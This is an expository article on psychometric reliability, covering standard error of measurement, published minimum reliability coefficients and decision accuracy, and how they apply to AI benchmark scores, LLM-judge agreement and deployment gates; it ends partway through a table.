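# How reliable an evaluation score must be before it decides one case

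## Why a group comparison tolerates error that a decision about one case does not

Psychometrics is the science of measuring people's knowledge, abilities and typical behavior, mostly with tests. Every test score contains some error, and psychometricians have long held that a score used to decide about one person must be more precise than a score used to compare groups. A test can therefore be good enough for comparing groups but too crude for deciding about one person.

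Suppose a university gives all its applicants a mathematics test. A researcher uses the scores to find out whether applicants who took a preparatory course did better, on average, than those who did not. The admissions office uses the same scores to admit or reject each applicant. If one applicant sleeps badly and scores eight points lower as a result, the researcher's averages hardly change, because they are based on several hundred people, but the lost points may lead the admissions office to reject that applicant.

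A deployment gate is a decision to approve, restrict or block the release of one AI model, and evaluation results play a stated part in it. AI developers making this decision are in the same position as the admissions office. Researchers who compare the average safety scores of many models trained in two different ways are in the position of the university's researcher.

### What a score contains

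Traub and Rowley, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Understanding Reliability* (1991), imagine one student taking the same test a hundred times without learning from it or getting tired of it. The scores still vary, because attention wanders and some guesses are lucky. In their illustration, the scores have an average of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The score from any one sitting is the observed score, the long-run average is the true score, and the standard deviation is the standard error of measurement, or SEM.

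The name "true score" is misleading because it suggests the truth about the student. A student who is good at taking tests may score above their real knowledge every time, and their true score includes that advantage. The term also has no fixed meaning until someone defines what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025) stress in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that the investigator chooses what varies between repetitions, such as the questions, markers or days, and that each choice defines a different true score and a different error.

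Random error varies from one repetition to the next and averages out to zero. Systematic error shifts every repetition the same way, so it is part of the true score and repetition cannot remove it. For example, a programming mistake that gives every applicant ten extra marks adds no random error. It doesn't affect the researcher's comparison, because the ten marks cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. But if the admissions office uses a fixed pass mark, it will admit people it should have turned away.

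The algebra is short. Write the observed score as X, the true score as T and the random error as E:

X = T + E

Across a group of people the errors have no correlation with the true scores, so the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

variance of X = variance of T + variance of E

The reliability coefficient is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores. It runs from 0, where all the differences between people are noise, to 1, where none are. The error variance is then the observed variance times (1 − reliability), and taking the square root gives the formula that most test manuals use:

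SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores in the group.

One sitting of a test is not enough to determine its reliability. An observed variance of 100 could be 90 true-score variance and 10 error variance, or 40 and 60, and the scores would look the same. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, credit the psychologist Charles Spearman with the solution, published in 1904, of giving everyone a second test. Two tests are parallel forms if each person has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance on both. Because the errors on the two forms are unrelated, the two sets of results share only the true scores, and the correlation between the two sets equals the reliability coefficient.

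Real tests are only approximately parallel. Traub and Rowley report results for 199 eighth-grade students who took two 30-question mathematics tests built to be interchangeable. The scores correlated at .63, compared with .86 for a pair of vocabulary tests taken by the same students. Students near the top of one mathematics form tended to be near the top of the other, which is all that a study of averages needs. But one student fell from 27 to 16, and another rose from 5 to 16. With a pass mark of 15, the second student would have failed one form and passed the other.

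### What averaging does to the error

If the university's test has an observed standard deviation of 15 and an SEM of 6, the observed variance is 225 and the error variance is 36, so the reliability is 1 − 36/225 = .84. That is above the .70 or .80 that researchers usually ask for in group studies.

If random errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 SEMs of zero, so the margin around one applicant's score is 1.96 × 6, or about 11.8 points either way. An observed score of 110 is therefore compatible with a true score from about 98 to 122. This range assumes that the SEM is the same at every score level, and Lee and Harris point out that it typically is not.

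Averaging the scores of 100 applicants reduces the random error from 6 points in each score to 0.6 points in the average, because some applicants' good luck offsets others' bad luck. Their errors are independent, so the variance of the total error is 100 × 36. Dividing the total by 100 to get the average divides the variance by 100², which leaves 36/100, or 0.36. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6.

The full standard error of that average is larger, 15/√100 = 1.5 points, because it also reflects which 100 people happened to be tested. A test with no measurement error would reduce the researcher's standard error only from 1.5 to about 1.37 points, but it would remove the applicant's 11.8-point margin. The 95% margin for a difference between two groups of 100 is about 4.2 points, compared with about 16.6 points, from measurement error alone, for a difference between two applicants.

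This depends on the errors being independent. If a fire alarm interrupts all 100 applicants in the same room, they all lose points, and averaging their scores does not reduce the loss.

It would be wrong to conclude that group results are automatically safe. A group average has a source of error that a single score lacks, namely the sampling of people, and better testing does nothing about it. For the same test, the uncertainty splits up as follows (the two parts combine as squares, so they do not add up directly):

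| People tested | Standard error of the average | Part from measurement error | Part from the sampling of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average score of six people is a slightly worse guide to the wider group than one applicant's score is to that applicant's true score. Testing everybody in a school does not help if the conclusion is about the school's teaching, because this year's pupils are a sample of all the pupils who will pass through it.

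Rankings of groups can be even less reliable. If schools' true averages have a standard deviation of only 2 points and 25 pupils take the test in each school, the variance between schools is 4 and the error variance of each school's average is 9, so the reliability of the school averages is 4/13, or .31. The same test ranks the pupils within each school with a reliability of .84.

### What noise costs a research comparison

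Group research does pay for measurement error, in a different currency. Researchers usually express a difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that results on different scales are comparable. Random error leaves the gap between the two averages where it was, on average, but it widens the spread of scores, and so the standardized difference shrinks. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the size of the effect:

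observed difference = true difference × √reliability

At a reliability of .70, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations shows up as about 0.42. If the researcher also uses an imperfect instrument to sort people into the groups, such as patients and healthy people, the difference shrinks a second time. When the score and the sorting instrument both have a reliability of .70, the observed difference is 0.35.

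A smaller difference takes more people to detect. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, and therefore to the reliability. A two-sided significance test at the 5% level needs about 126 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.50, and about 180 for a difference of 0.42. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, calculated that detecting a true difference of 0.80 with a one-sided significance test requires 42 people if the measure is perfectly reliable and 388 if its reliability is .10. With enough people, even a measure with 90% of its score variance due to noise can show whether two groups differ.

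Researchers can also undo the shrinkage after the fact. If the observed difference is 0.40 and the reliability is .25, the true difference is 0.40/√.25 = 0.80. Ellis notes that this correction needs a known reliability, not a high one. Nothing comparable exists for a single score, because the error in it could have gone either way. The most one can do is pull the score towards the average of the group the person belongs to, on the grounds that extreme scores are partly luck. Revelle and Condon give the example of a trainee pilot who scores 70 on a flying test with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of .5. The best estimate of the pilot's true score is 60, and they put the 95% interval at 32 to 88. (They use the ordinary SEM for the width. Using the group information there as well would narrow it to roughly 40 to 80, which is still two standard deviations wide.)

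Researchers disagree about whether low reliability harms group comparisons. Karvelis and Diaconescu quote half a dozen papers suggesting that it does not, and they regard this as a plain mistake. By contrast, Krajcsi (2026) argues in *Reliability and statistical power* that the reliability coefficient has no direct effect on a comparison of averages. The background to this dispute is *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017), which describes how well-established laboratory tasks that produce robust effects may measure individuals poorly. In the Stroop task, for instance, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red". The effect appears even in small samples, yet a person's score on one occasion is often a poor guide to their score on the next.

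Krajcsi explains that the chance of detecting an effect depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio. If the university gave its test to a much more uniform group, whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 6, and the SEM stayed at 6, the reliability would drop from .84 to .50. The observed standard deviation would also drop, from 15 to about 8.5. The effect of a course that adds 5 points to everyone's score would then be easier to detect, despite the lower reliability, because the difference would be 0.59 standard deviations instead of 0.33.

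The two positions are compatible because they hold different things constant. Karvelis and Diaconescu hold the true difference constant in units of the true spread, so the gap in points grows when people differ more. That suits a comparison of patients with healthy people, who may fall in different parts of one continuum, but not a course that adds 5 points to everybody. According to both papers, reducing noise helps when the people stay the same. The square-root rule is therefore a fair guide to what happens when a researcher swaps a good test for a noisier one in the same population, but it doesn't reliably show whether a task with low reliability in one population can detect an effect there.

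Nobody in this dispute claims that a solid group difference allows conclusions about individuals. Karvelis and Diaconescu cite a calculation that a measure must separate two groups by at least 1.66 standard deviations to classify 80% of each group's members correctly. Researchers call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations "large" and rarely see one. A study with 126 people will usually detect a difference of 0.50, but using a measure with that difference to assign individuals to groups would be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

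### More people, or more testing

A researcher comparing groups can reduce the noise by recruiting more people. An admissions office deciding about one applicant learns nothing new about the error in that applicant's score by testing others. It can reduce that error only by measuring the applicant more or better.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect of measuring more. If a test has reliability r, and one makes it k times as long with questions of the same kind, the new reliability is

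kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Traub and Rowley apply the Spearman-Brown formula to a teacher's 30-question test with a reliability of .72. Doubling the test to 60 questions gives 2 × .72 / 1.72, or about .84. Doubling it again to 120 gives about .91, so the last 60 questions add about .07, compared with about .12 for the 30 before them. The prediction also becomes less certain as the test gets longer, because the formula holds only if the added questions behave like the old ones and students treat them the same way, and a student facing the 110th question may be bored or resentful.

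For one person's score, the SEM is a better measure of improvement in precision than the reliability coefficient. On a fixed scale, the SEM is inversely proportional to the square root of the test's length, so the admissions office would need a test four times as long to halve the university test's SEM from 6 to 3 points. The reliability would rise from .84 to .95, but the applicant's margin would still be nearly 6 points either way. To reduce measurement error to the 0.6 points that the researcher gets by averaging 100 applicants, the office would have to give one applicant the equivalent of 100 tests.

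Improving a test's questions can sometimes make its scores more reliable when adding questions cannot. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023), Kucina and colleagues redesigned several laboratory tasks, including the Stroop task, so that people had to process the conflicting information more fully. Over five experiments, two of the new versions gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials per task, an improvement on benchmark data from the standard tasks.

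### A standard for group research, and where it stops

If researchers can increase precision by either testing more people or using longer tests, there should be a best mixture of the two. Ellis used this idea to derive a reliability standard for comparisons of group averages, to replace the customary .70 or .80, which he thought had no rational defence. In his view, attenuation does not justify the customary values, because testing more people can compensate for it, and neither does common practice, because appealing to what most researchers already accept is circular.

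His argument runs as follows. Each participant costs something before taking the test, for recruitment, instructions and whatever the experiment does to them. Call that cost b, call the cost of the test c, and choose the unit so that b + c = 1. Making the test k times as long raises the cost of a study with n participants to n(b + ck). The study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, depends for practical purposes on the product of the reliability and n. Ellis put the Spearman-Brown formula into that product and looked for the test length that reaches a given power at the lowest cost. It is

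k = √[ ((1 − r)/r) × (b/c) ]

The existing test already has the best length (k = 1) when r = 1 − c, where c is the test's share of the cost of the study. Ellis called this value of r the efficient reliability.

If the test takes 10 minutes of a one-hour experiment, the efficient reliability is .83. For a trial of psychotherapy with 16 hour-long sessions and half an hour of questionnaires, it is .97, because each patient is so expensive that an unreliable measurement wastes most of the investment. For a five-question scale in a short web survey, it is .55. Raising reliability above the efficient level can reduce power. Ellis considers a test whose reliability and efficient reliability are both .60, in a study that can afford 50 participants. Raising the reliability to .90 takes a test six times as long, so the same budget covers only 16 people. Power falls because the product of reliability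 and participants drops by half, from 30 to about 15.

Ellis recommends that the reliability of the outcome measure be close to the efficient value, but he wants this rule applied leniently. If .95 would be efficient, .90 is fine, but at .70 readers may fairly ask why the researchers did not use a better test. The rule applies to studies whose main purpose is to determine whether group averages differ, provided the test measures the right thing.

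Ellis explicitly leaves out decisions about individuals. He does so at the start, citing earlier authors who held that such decisions need different standards, and again when he considers reliabilities far below .70, which he calls inadequate for individual diagnostic decisions. His derivation cannot extend to these decisions because it trades test length against the number of participants, and a decision about one applicant fixes that number at one. Ellis suggests that short tests with a reliability as low as .30 may be useful to develop for some group studies. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, such a test has an SEM of 12.5 points, and the margin around one person's score is nearly 25 points in each direction.

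## The published minimum coefficients and why they vary with the group tested

Ellis set aside decisions about individuals because other authors had already proposed separate standards for them, in the form of minimum reliability coefficients. The best known is .90, which many researchers treat as the point where a test becomes precise enough to decide about one person. Such a minimum is easy to check, but the reasoning behind the usual figures is less precise than the figures themselves, which are given to two decimal places. These minimums also have a basic defect, because a test's coefficient changes with the group that takes it, even if the test measures each individual equally well.

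### Kelley's and Nunnally's figures

The American psychologist Truman Kelley published an early set of minimums in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). Later writers usually give his figures like this:

| Use of the scores | Minimum reliability |
|---|---|
| Judging the level of a group | .50 |
| Judging differences between a group's levels in two or more performances | .90 |
| Judging the level of one person | .94 |
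| Judging differences between one person's levels in two or more performances | .98 |

The SEM is about 0.71 standard deviations at a reliability of .50 and about 0.24 at .94, so Kelley wanted roughly three times as much precision for a person as for a group.

There is a good reason to ask more of differences. When a teacher subtracts a pupil's reading score from their arithmetic score, much of the true-score variation disappears, because pupils who are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. The errors are unrelated, so they add up. If both scores have reliability r and the same standard deviation, and they correlate at c, then

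reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two scores correlate at .70 and each has a reliability of .94, the difference between them has a reliability of only .80. Raising both scores' reliabilities to .98 raises the reliability of the difference to .93.

Most researchers today instead cite the psychologist Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*, published in 1967 and revised in 1978 and, with Ira Bernstein, in 1994. As the 1978 edition is usually quoted, a reliability of .70 is enough in the early stages of research and .80 is enough for basic research. When important decisions depend on a person's exact score, .90 is the minimum and .95 is the desirable standard. Writers who compare the editions report that the 1967 standard for early research was lower, at .50 or .60.

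The .80 and the .90 have different justifications. Ellis quotes Nunnally's view that going much beyond .80 in basic research is "often wasteful of time and funds", because it has little effect on correlations. For example, if two qualities have a true correlation of .50 and a researcher measures one of them perfectly, the observed correlation is about .45 when the other measure has a reliability of .80, and about .47 when it has a reliability of .90. The gain is less than .03, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, the test must be 2.25 times as long to achieve it.

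For one person's score, the same lengthening cuts the SEM by nearly 30%. Nunnally argued for the higher figures by noting that even at a reliability of .90, the SEM is almost a third of a standard deviation (by the SEM formula, the square root of 1 − .90 is .32). The table gives the SEM and the 95% margin for each of his figures, in standard deviations of the observed scores. The last column converts the margin into percentiles for someone whose true score is exactly average, assuming that scores and errors follow a normal distribution.

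| Reliability | SEM | 95% margin either way | Where an exactly average person may land |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | .55 | 1.07 | 14th to 86th percentile |
| .80 | .45 | .88 | 19th to 81st percentile |
| .90 | .32 | .62 | 27th to 73rd percentile |
| .95 | .22 | .44 | 33rd to 67th percentile |

The table gives good reason to think that .70 is too low for decisions about individuals. It gives much less reason to set the minimum at .90 in particular, because the margin shrinks smoothly as reliability rises, with no break at .90. Someone who found a margin of .62 standard deviations unacceptable could reasonably object to .44 as well.

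Whether .90 is enough also depends on how far the person's score is from the pass mark. At that reliability the SEM is .32 standard deviations, so measurement error is unlikely to change the result for an applicant two standard deviations above the mark. But an applicant whose true score is right at the mark can pass or fail by luck even if the reliability is .95. Nunnally's figures are not based on where the pass mark is, so they cannot be used to work out how often a pass or fail decision would be right.

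### How .70 became a general licence

Of Nunnally's figures, .70 is the most widely cited. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (2006), Charles Lance, Marcus Butts and Lawrence Michels traced it and several other rules of thumb to their origins. They found that researchers were citing Nunnally for the claim that .70 is adequate in general, when he had offered it for early research only and had called for higher reliability in most other settings.

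The psychologist Jose Cortina had noticed this habit well before that. Ellis cites his observation that authors usually present a coefficient alpha above .70 without comment and make no further attempt to improve the test. Alpha is the most common estimate of reliability, and researchers calculate it from how strongly the answers to a test's questions vary together.

A researcher can also reach an alpha of .70 by adding questions rather than improving them. Ellis constructs a test in which half the questions measure one quality and half measure another, unrelated one. Alpha is .35 with four questions and .80 with twenty. The longer test gives more repeatable totals, but its questions are no more closely related than before, and a reader who sees only the .80 might well think they all measure one thing.

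Reliability estimates also depend on which coefficient is used. In *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015) simulated two raters' scores for 2,000 nursing students on 28 items. Coefficient alpha was .67, coefficient omega, another common estimate, was .75, and the generalizability coefficient, which allows for raters who rank the students differently, was .61. Sijtsma and van der Ark consider only the generalizability coefficient appropriate here, because the other two treat the two raters' scores of one student as if they came from two different students. A researcher who needed a value above .70 could report omega, even though the coefficient they consider appropriate is below .70.

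### A professional judgment instead of a number

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American reference work on testing, gives no minimum reliability coefficient. Three associations publish it jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Ellis noticed that the edition current when he wrote had no minimum, and the associations did not add one in the 2014 edition.

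They instead set out the principle that the need for precision grows with the consequences of the decision. They call for more precision when a decision is hard to undo, such as rejecting a candidate for a professional school or making a clinical judgment, in a legal case, that someone has suffered a serious cognitive injury. Less precise scores may be enough if other information will corroborate the decision or if an initial mistake can easily be corrected. The minimum acceptable level for any measure of precision is a matter of professional judgment.

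The associations say that test developers must supply evidence about precision and that the people who use the scores must decide whether it is good enough for their purpose. A developer therefore cannot just declare a test "reliable". Reporting that "the reliability is .90" is not enough either, because different methods of estimation capture different errors. The associations want to know, for instance, that the figure is the correlation between two forms of the test given on successive days, and that the students were 400 tenth-graders from middle-class suburban schools in one state.

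This position is easier to defend than a universal .90, since no single figure could suit both a classroom quiz and a medical licence. But it indicates only when reliability should be higher, not how much higher. Two competent professionals could require .85 and .95 for the same admissions test, and both could claim to be following the *Standards*. With a fixed minimum, an outsider can at least see when a test falls short. Turning the principle into a definite requirement means estimating how much harm each kind of wrong decision does.

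The *Standards* are being revised, but the published position has not changed yet. The newest English edition among AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files* is still that of 2014. The associations named the revision committee in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a session on 10 April about the opening part of the book, which includes the chapter on reliability. At another joint session, AERA and NCME invited members to react to proposed changes in the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests, and to raise concerns about the "ongoing revision".

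Measurement specialists show little sign of pressing for a fixed minimum coefficient. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) describes what NCME's members wanted from the new edition. On the reliability chapter, respondents asked for guidance on tests built into educational software and on newer statistical models of test scores. The report includes no request for a fixed minimum, but this is weak evidence because only 69 of about 1,700 members sent usable answers.

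### One test with two coefficients

The main objection to any minimum coefficient is that a test's reliability depends on the group that takes it. Suppose a test has an SEM of 3 points for everyone who takes it. In a school with a wide mix of pupils, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 10, so the reliability is 1 − 9/100 = .91. In a selective school, where the pupils are more alike, the standard deviation is 5, so the reliability is 1 − 9/25 = .64.

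A pupil who moved from the first school to the second would keep the same SEM and the same margin of 5.9 points either way. Yet the test meets Nunnally's minimum for decisions about individual pupils in the first school, while in the second it falls below even his minimum for early research.

If the SEM is the same in two groups, one can convert the coefficient from one group to the other:

new reliability = 1 − (old SD / new SD)² × (1 − old reliability)

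The adjusted coefficient here is 1 − 4 × .09 = .64. The associations ask anyone who adjusts a coefficient to report the unadjusted value too and, if the formula assumes a constant SEM, to defend that assumption.

Because reliability depends on the group tested, developers can easily make a test look more reliable by pooling age groups. Suppose the scores in each of three school years have a standard deviation of 5, as in the selective school, and a reliability of .64, and each year's average is 10 points above the last. Pooling the three years raises the observed variance from 25 to about 92 and the reliability to .90. No pupil's score has become more precise, because pooling has only added the large, uninteresting difference between younger and older children. The *Standards* warn about this practice and call for separate figures for each year.

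Two tests with equal coefficients can also differ in precision. A test with a reliability of .90 in a national sample with a standard deviation of 15 has a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 4.7 points. A second test on the same scale, with a reliability of .90 in a selected group with a standard deviation of 6, has an SEM of 1.9 points.

The lower coefficient in the selective school is correct. The pupils' scores there are closer together, so the same error puts two pupils in the wrong order more often. If the school wants to pick its ten best pupils, the .64 is a good reason for caution. If it wants to know whether one pupil has reached a fixed pass mark, the spread of the other pupils' scores is irrelevant, and the school needs the SEM, particularly at scores near the mark, and the distance between the pupil's score and the mark.

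Sijtsma and van der Ark call it "misguided" to advise that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability exceeds .80 or .90, and they name Nunnally and Bernstein's textbook as one source of that advice. They say researchers need to consider the standard error of measurement (SEM) for individuals. They argue from the definition of reliability, which is the squared correlation between observed and true scores. A correlation describes how two sets of scores are related across a group, so it cannot be a property of one person's score.

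This criticism is right about the rule as people apply it, but slightly unfair to Nunnally, who justified .90 in terms of the SEM. The rule in effect requires the SEM to be less than a third of a standard deviation. The problem is that the standard deviation depends on which group the researcher tested, and it can double without any change in how well the test measures a person.

### What a coefficient is still good for

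A defender of coefficients can reply that the SEM has a problem too, because it is measured in points, and points mean different things on different tests. An SEM of 30 on a test scored from 200 to 800 may be better or worse than an SEM of 3 on a test scored from 0 to 60. If the same applicants take both tests, and their scores have standard deviations of 100 and 6, the reliabilities are .91 and .75. The first test separates these applicants better, despite its larger SEM, so the coefficient is more useful to an admissions office choosing between the two.

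The *Standards* accepts this use but adds that such comparisons are rarely straightforward. The groups must be equally varied, the coefficients must cover the same sources of error, and comparing a long test with a short one is unfair unless the difference in length is stated. The *Standards* regards the SEM as generally more informative for interpreting one applicant's score once the office has chosen its test.

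A second advantage of coefficients is that they let psychometricians estimate the SEM without repeatedly testing one person. Repeating a test to find one person's SEM directly does not work, because people remember questions and lose patience. Sijtsma and van der Ark explain that the theory requires us to imagine the person being brainwashed between sittings. Psychometricians instead estimate a coefficient from a group and calculate the SEM from it.

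### When the group is a set of AI models

A researcher can calculate a reliability coefficient for an AI benchmark by treating AI models as the test takers. The coefficient then describes how well the benchmark separates the models the researcher chose.

Suppose a safety benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and has an SEM of 3 points. One researcher runs it on 20 models, including some small and outdated ones, and finds a standard deviation of 20, so the reliability is 1 − 9/400, or .98. Another runs it on the newest model from each of five leading developers and finds a standard deviation of 4, so the reliability is 1 − 9/16, or .44. If a new model scores 84 and the limit for release is 80, the margin around its score runs from about 78 to 90, whichever coefficient appears in the benchmark's documentation.

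The choice of group is harder to check with AI models than in human testing. A school test usually has a natural population, such as all the eighth-graders in a country, and a developer who uses a different group is expected to explain why. There is no agreed population of AI models, so somebody has to decide whether to count three versions of one model as three cases, and whether to include models that nobody uses any more. Adding a few very weak models will nearly always raise the coefficient. A coefficient can also go out of date within months. If new models all score within a few points of each other, it falls even though each score is as precise as before.

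A high reliability coefficient across models is weak evidence that a benchmark is reliable enough for deciding whether to deploy one of them. It shows that the benchmark can distinguish very different models, but the model being considered may be very similar to models that developers have already released.

AI developers can give a model the same test many times, resetting it between runs so that it has no memory of earlier ones. Psychometricians can't do this with people. Developers can therefore measure the SEM of one particular model directly, without testing a group of other models. The result includes only the sources of error that vary from run to run, so repeating the same tasks 50 times doesn't show how the score would change with different tasks.

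### Minimum agreement between scorers

People have begun to propose minimum coefficients for AI evaluations as well, but for agreement between scorers, which is narrower than the reliability of a model's score. In many evaluations, a scorer has to decide whether an answer was safe or a task succeeded. The scorer may be a human or a judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement for evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

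The measure of agreement he uses for these minimums is Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis. (Coefficient alpha is a different statistic.) Its basic form is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative value means the scorers disagree more than chance would predict.

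Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Suppose two scorers each label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They both call 90 answers safe and 2 unsafe, and they disagree about the other 8, so their agreement is 92%. Because 188 of their 200 labels are "safe", they would disagree about only 11% of the answers even if the labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is therefore 1 − .08/.113, or .29.

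If they instead label a more balanced set, both calling 46 answers safe and 46 unsafe and again disagreeing about 8, chance disagreement is about 50% and alpha is .84. So Krippendorff's alpha also depends on the spread of the cases. It is a better guide than raw agreement, but anyone who quotes it for a safety evaluation should say how many of the answers were unsafe. An evaluator could raise alpha considerably by checking agreement on a set with many more unsafe answers than the real evaluation produces.

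Krippendorff's alpha also works with any number of scorers and with missing ratings. For graded scales, it weights disagreements by their size, so a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 4 against a 5.

Caban's minimums rise with the consequences:

| Use of the scoring | Minimum alpha | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | .67 | Borrowed from Krippendorff |
| Safety, bias, fairness and risk scoring | .70 | Caban's proposal |
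| Scoring that gates deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting | .80 | Caban's proposal |

Caban reports that Krippendorff treated .80 as the threshold for reliable conclusions and .667 as the floor for tentative ones. Caban's new claim is that .80 is the right level for a deployment decision, but he proposes .70 and .80 without calculating how often scorers at those levels would cause a wrong decision. He also sets a minimum of .70 for a different coefficient, which measures how closely results with simulated users match those with real users. He calls this minimum a round number just above Krippendorff's .67.

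He is also a little inconsistent about borrowing thresholds from other fields. He objects to Landis and Koch's popular scale, which labels agreement above .61 "substantial", on the grounds that it came from behavioral research with human raters and has no special authority for AI. But Krippendorff's figures come from a textbook on content analysis, and it isn't obvious why they should transfer any better.

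The thresholds would still rule out some automated scorers. Caban cites a 2026 study by Gurram that used Cohen's kappa, a similar chance-corrected measure for two fixed scorers. Two human annotators agreed with each other at .84. A single judge agreed with the humans at .57, a panel of three judges at .43, and a simple text-matching check at .05. If Caban's thresholds are applied to kappa, the humans meet the level for deployment, and none of the automated scorers meets even the level for exploration.

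Human raters can also fall far below the threshold. In another study that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses about mental health with an alpha of −.20. In such a case, Caban would keep the threshold and conclude that nobody has yet defined the quality being rated well enough to measure it reliably.

Nunnally's minimum of .90 for individuals applies to a person's total score, while Caban's .80 for deployment applies to the labels that scorers give to individual answers or tasks, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that Caban is more lenient. A model's total may combine hundreds of labels, and some of the scorers' independent errors will cancel out, so the total can be more reliable than the individual labels.

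### Caban's survey and the limits of agreement

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on AI evaluation, published or posted between 2022 and 2026, to see how they reported agreement. He found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of them (47%). He classified the papers first, and three language models from different developers then classified them independently. Alpha across the four classifications of which statistic a paper contained was .83, above his own threshold for deployment decisions. He acknowledges that between 8% and 10% of the quotations the language models supplied as evidence could not be found in the papers.

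Caban says that his survey's results, including the 47% of papers with this gap, are not an estimate for the field. He chose the papers to cover nine categories, some of which he expected to contain failures. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating of their own, so they had no agreement to report. Several others describe benchmarks scored by a fixed automatic rule, such as running a set of software tests. Caban counts these among the 26, but he argues elsewhere in the paper that agreement between scorers is undefined for such a rule because there is no second scorer. Those benchmarks need evidence that the rule is correct.

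Caban's broader finding, that 80% of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported it incompletely or had none, is much less reliable. When the three language models also made this judgment, alpha across all four raters was only .55, below the .67 he requires for exploratory work, and their estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban reports this disagreement and bases his argument on the count of 26 instead.

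High agreement between scorers is not enough to make an evaluation score reliable, because disagreement between scorers is only one source of error. The *Standards* points out that raters can agree closely about each performance while the person being tested does well on one task and badly on the next. Suppose the error variance of a model's safety score is 9, which gives an SEM of 3 points. If the choice of tasks and the variation between runs contribute 8 of that and disagreement between scorers contributes 1, perfect agreement would reduce the SEM only to about 2.8.

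Agreement also doesn't show that the scorers are right. Caban gives the example of a rule that accepts any answer containing the word "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France. The rule gives the same verdict each time it scores a given answer, but it accepts the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

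## How often a pass or fail decision would be right

An admissions office that knows its test has a reliability of .90 still doesn't know how many of its rejections are mistakes. A developer that blocks every model below a certain safety score has the same problem.

Psychometricians call the score that separates pass from fail, or approve from block, the cut score. They use two measures of how well a test sorts cases around it. Decision consistency is the proportion of cases that would get the same result on a second, equivalent test. Decision accuracy is the proportion of cases whose result matches the one their true score would give.

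Lee, Hanson and Brennan (2000), in *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories*, describe consistency as the reliability of the decisions and accuracy as closer to their validity. Accuracy in this sense is a little weaker than the word suggests, because true scores include systematic error. A benchmark's decisions can therefore be perfectly accurate while unsafe models pass.

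### From a coefficient to a share of decisions

Some geometry is enough to calculate both measures from the reliability coefficient if scores are normally distributed and the cut score is at the average. Lee and Harris give formulas for any cut score, but these need a computer.

Put the scores from two equivalent tests on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation equals the reliability r, so one can write the second score as

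Z₂ = r × Z₁ + √(1 − r²) × W

where Z₁ is the first score and W is unrelated noise on the same scale. Now plot each person as a point, with Z₁ along the horizontal axis and W along the vertical one. The cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any wedge with its tip at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees.

The line Z₁ = 0 separates people who pass the first test from people who fail it, and the line Z₂ = 0 does the same for the second test. Both lines go through the centre, and the angle between them is arccos(r). The people with a different result on each test lie in the two opposite wedges between the lines. At a reliability of .90 the angle is about 26 degrees, so the two wedges take up 52 of the 360 degrees, or 14%. The other 86% get the same result twice. In general,

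consistency = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For accuracy, put the true score in place of the second test. Reliability is the squared correlation between observed and true scores, so the correlation is now √r:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π

| Reliability | Decision consistency | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| .70 | 75% | 82% |
| .80 | 80% | 85% |
| .90 | 86% | 90% |
| .95 | 90% | 93% |

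Accuracy is higher than consistency because it compares one noisy result with an exact one, rather than two noisy results with each other. Deciding by coin toss would score 50% on both.

These figures are more useful to an admissions office than the coefficient because the office can weigh them against the cost of extra testing. With half the applicants failing, a test that meets Nunnally's minimum of .90 gives the wrong result to one applicant in ten. Reaching .95 takes a test about twice as long, by the Spearman-Brown formula, and makes about three more decisions in every hundred correct.

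### When few cases fail

Most tests don't fail half the people who take them. Suppose a clinic gives a memory test with a reliability of .90 to 1,000 people and refers the lowest-scoring 5% to a specialist. If scores are normally distributed, about 975 of the 1,000 decisions are right. But of the 50 people who fail, about 17 have true scores above the cut. Another 8 people pass with true scores below the cut, about a fifth of those who should have failed.

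| Share who fail | Decision consistency | Decision accuracy | Failures that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 90% | 10% |
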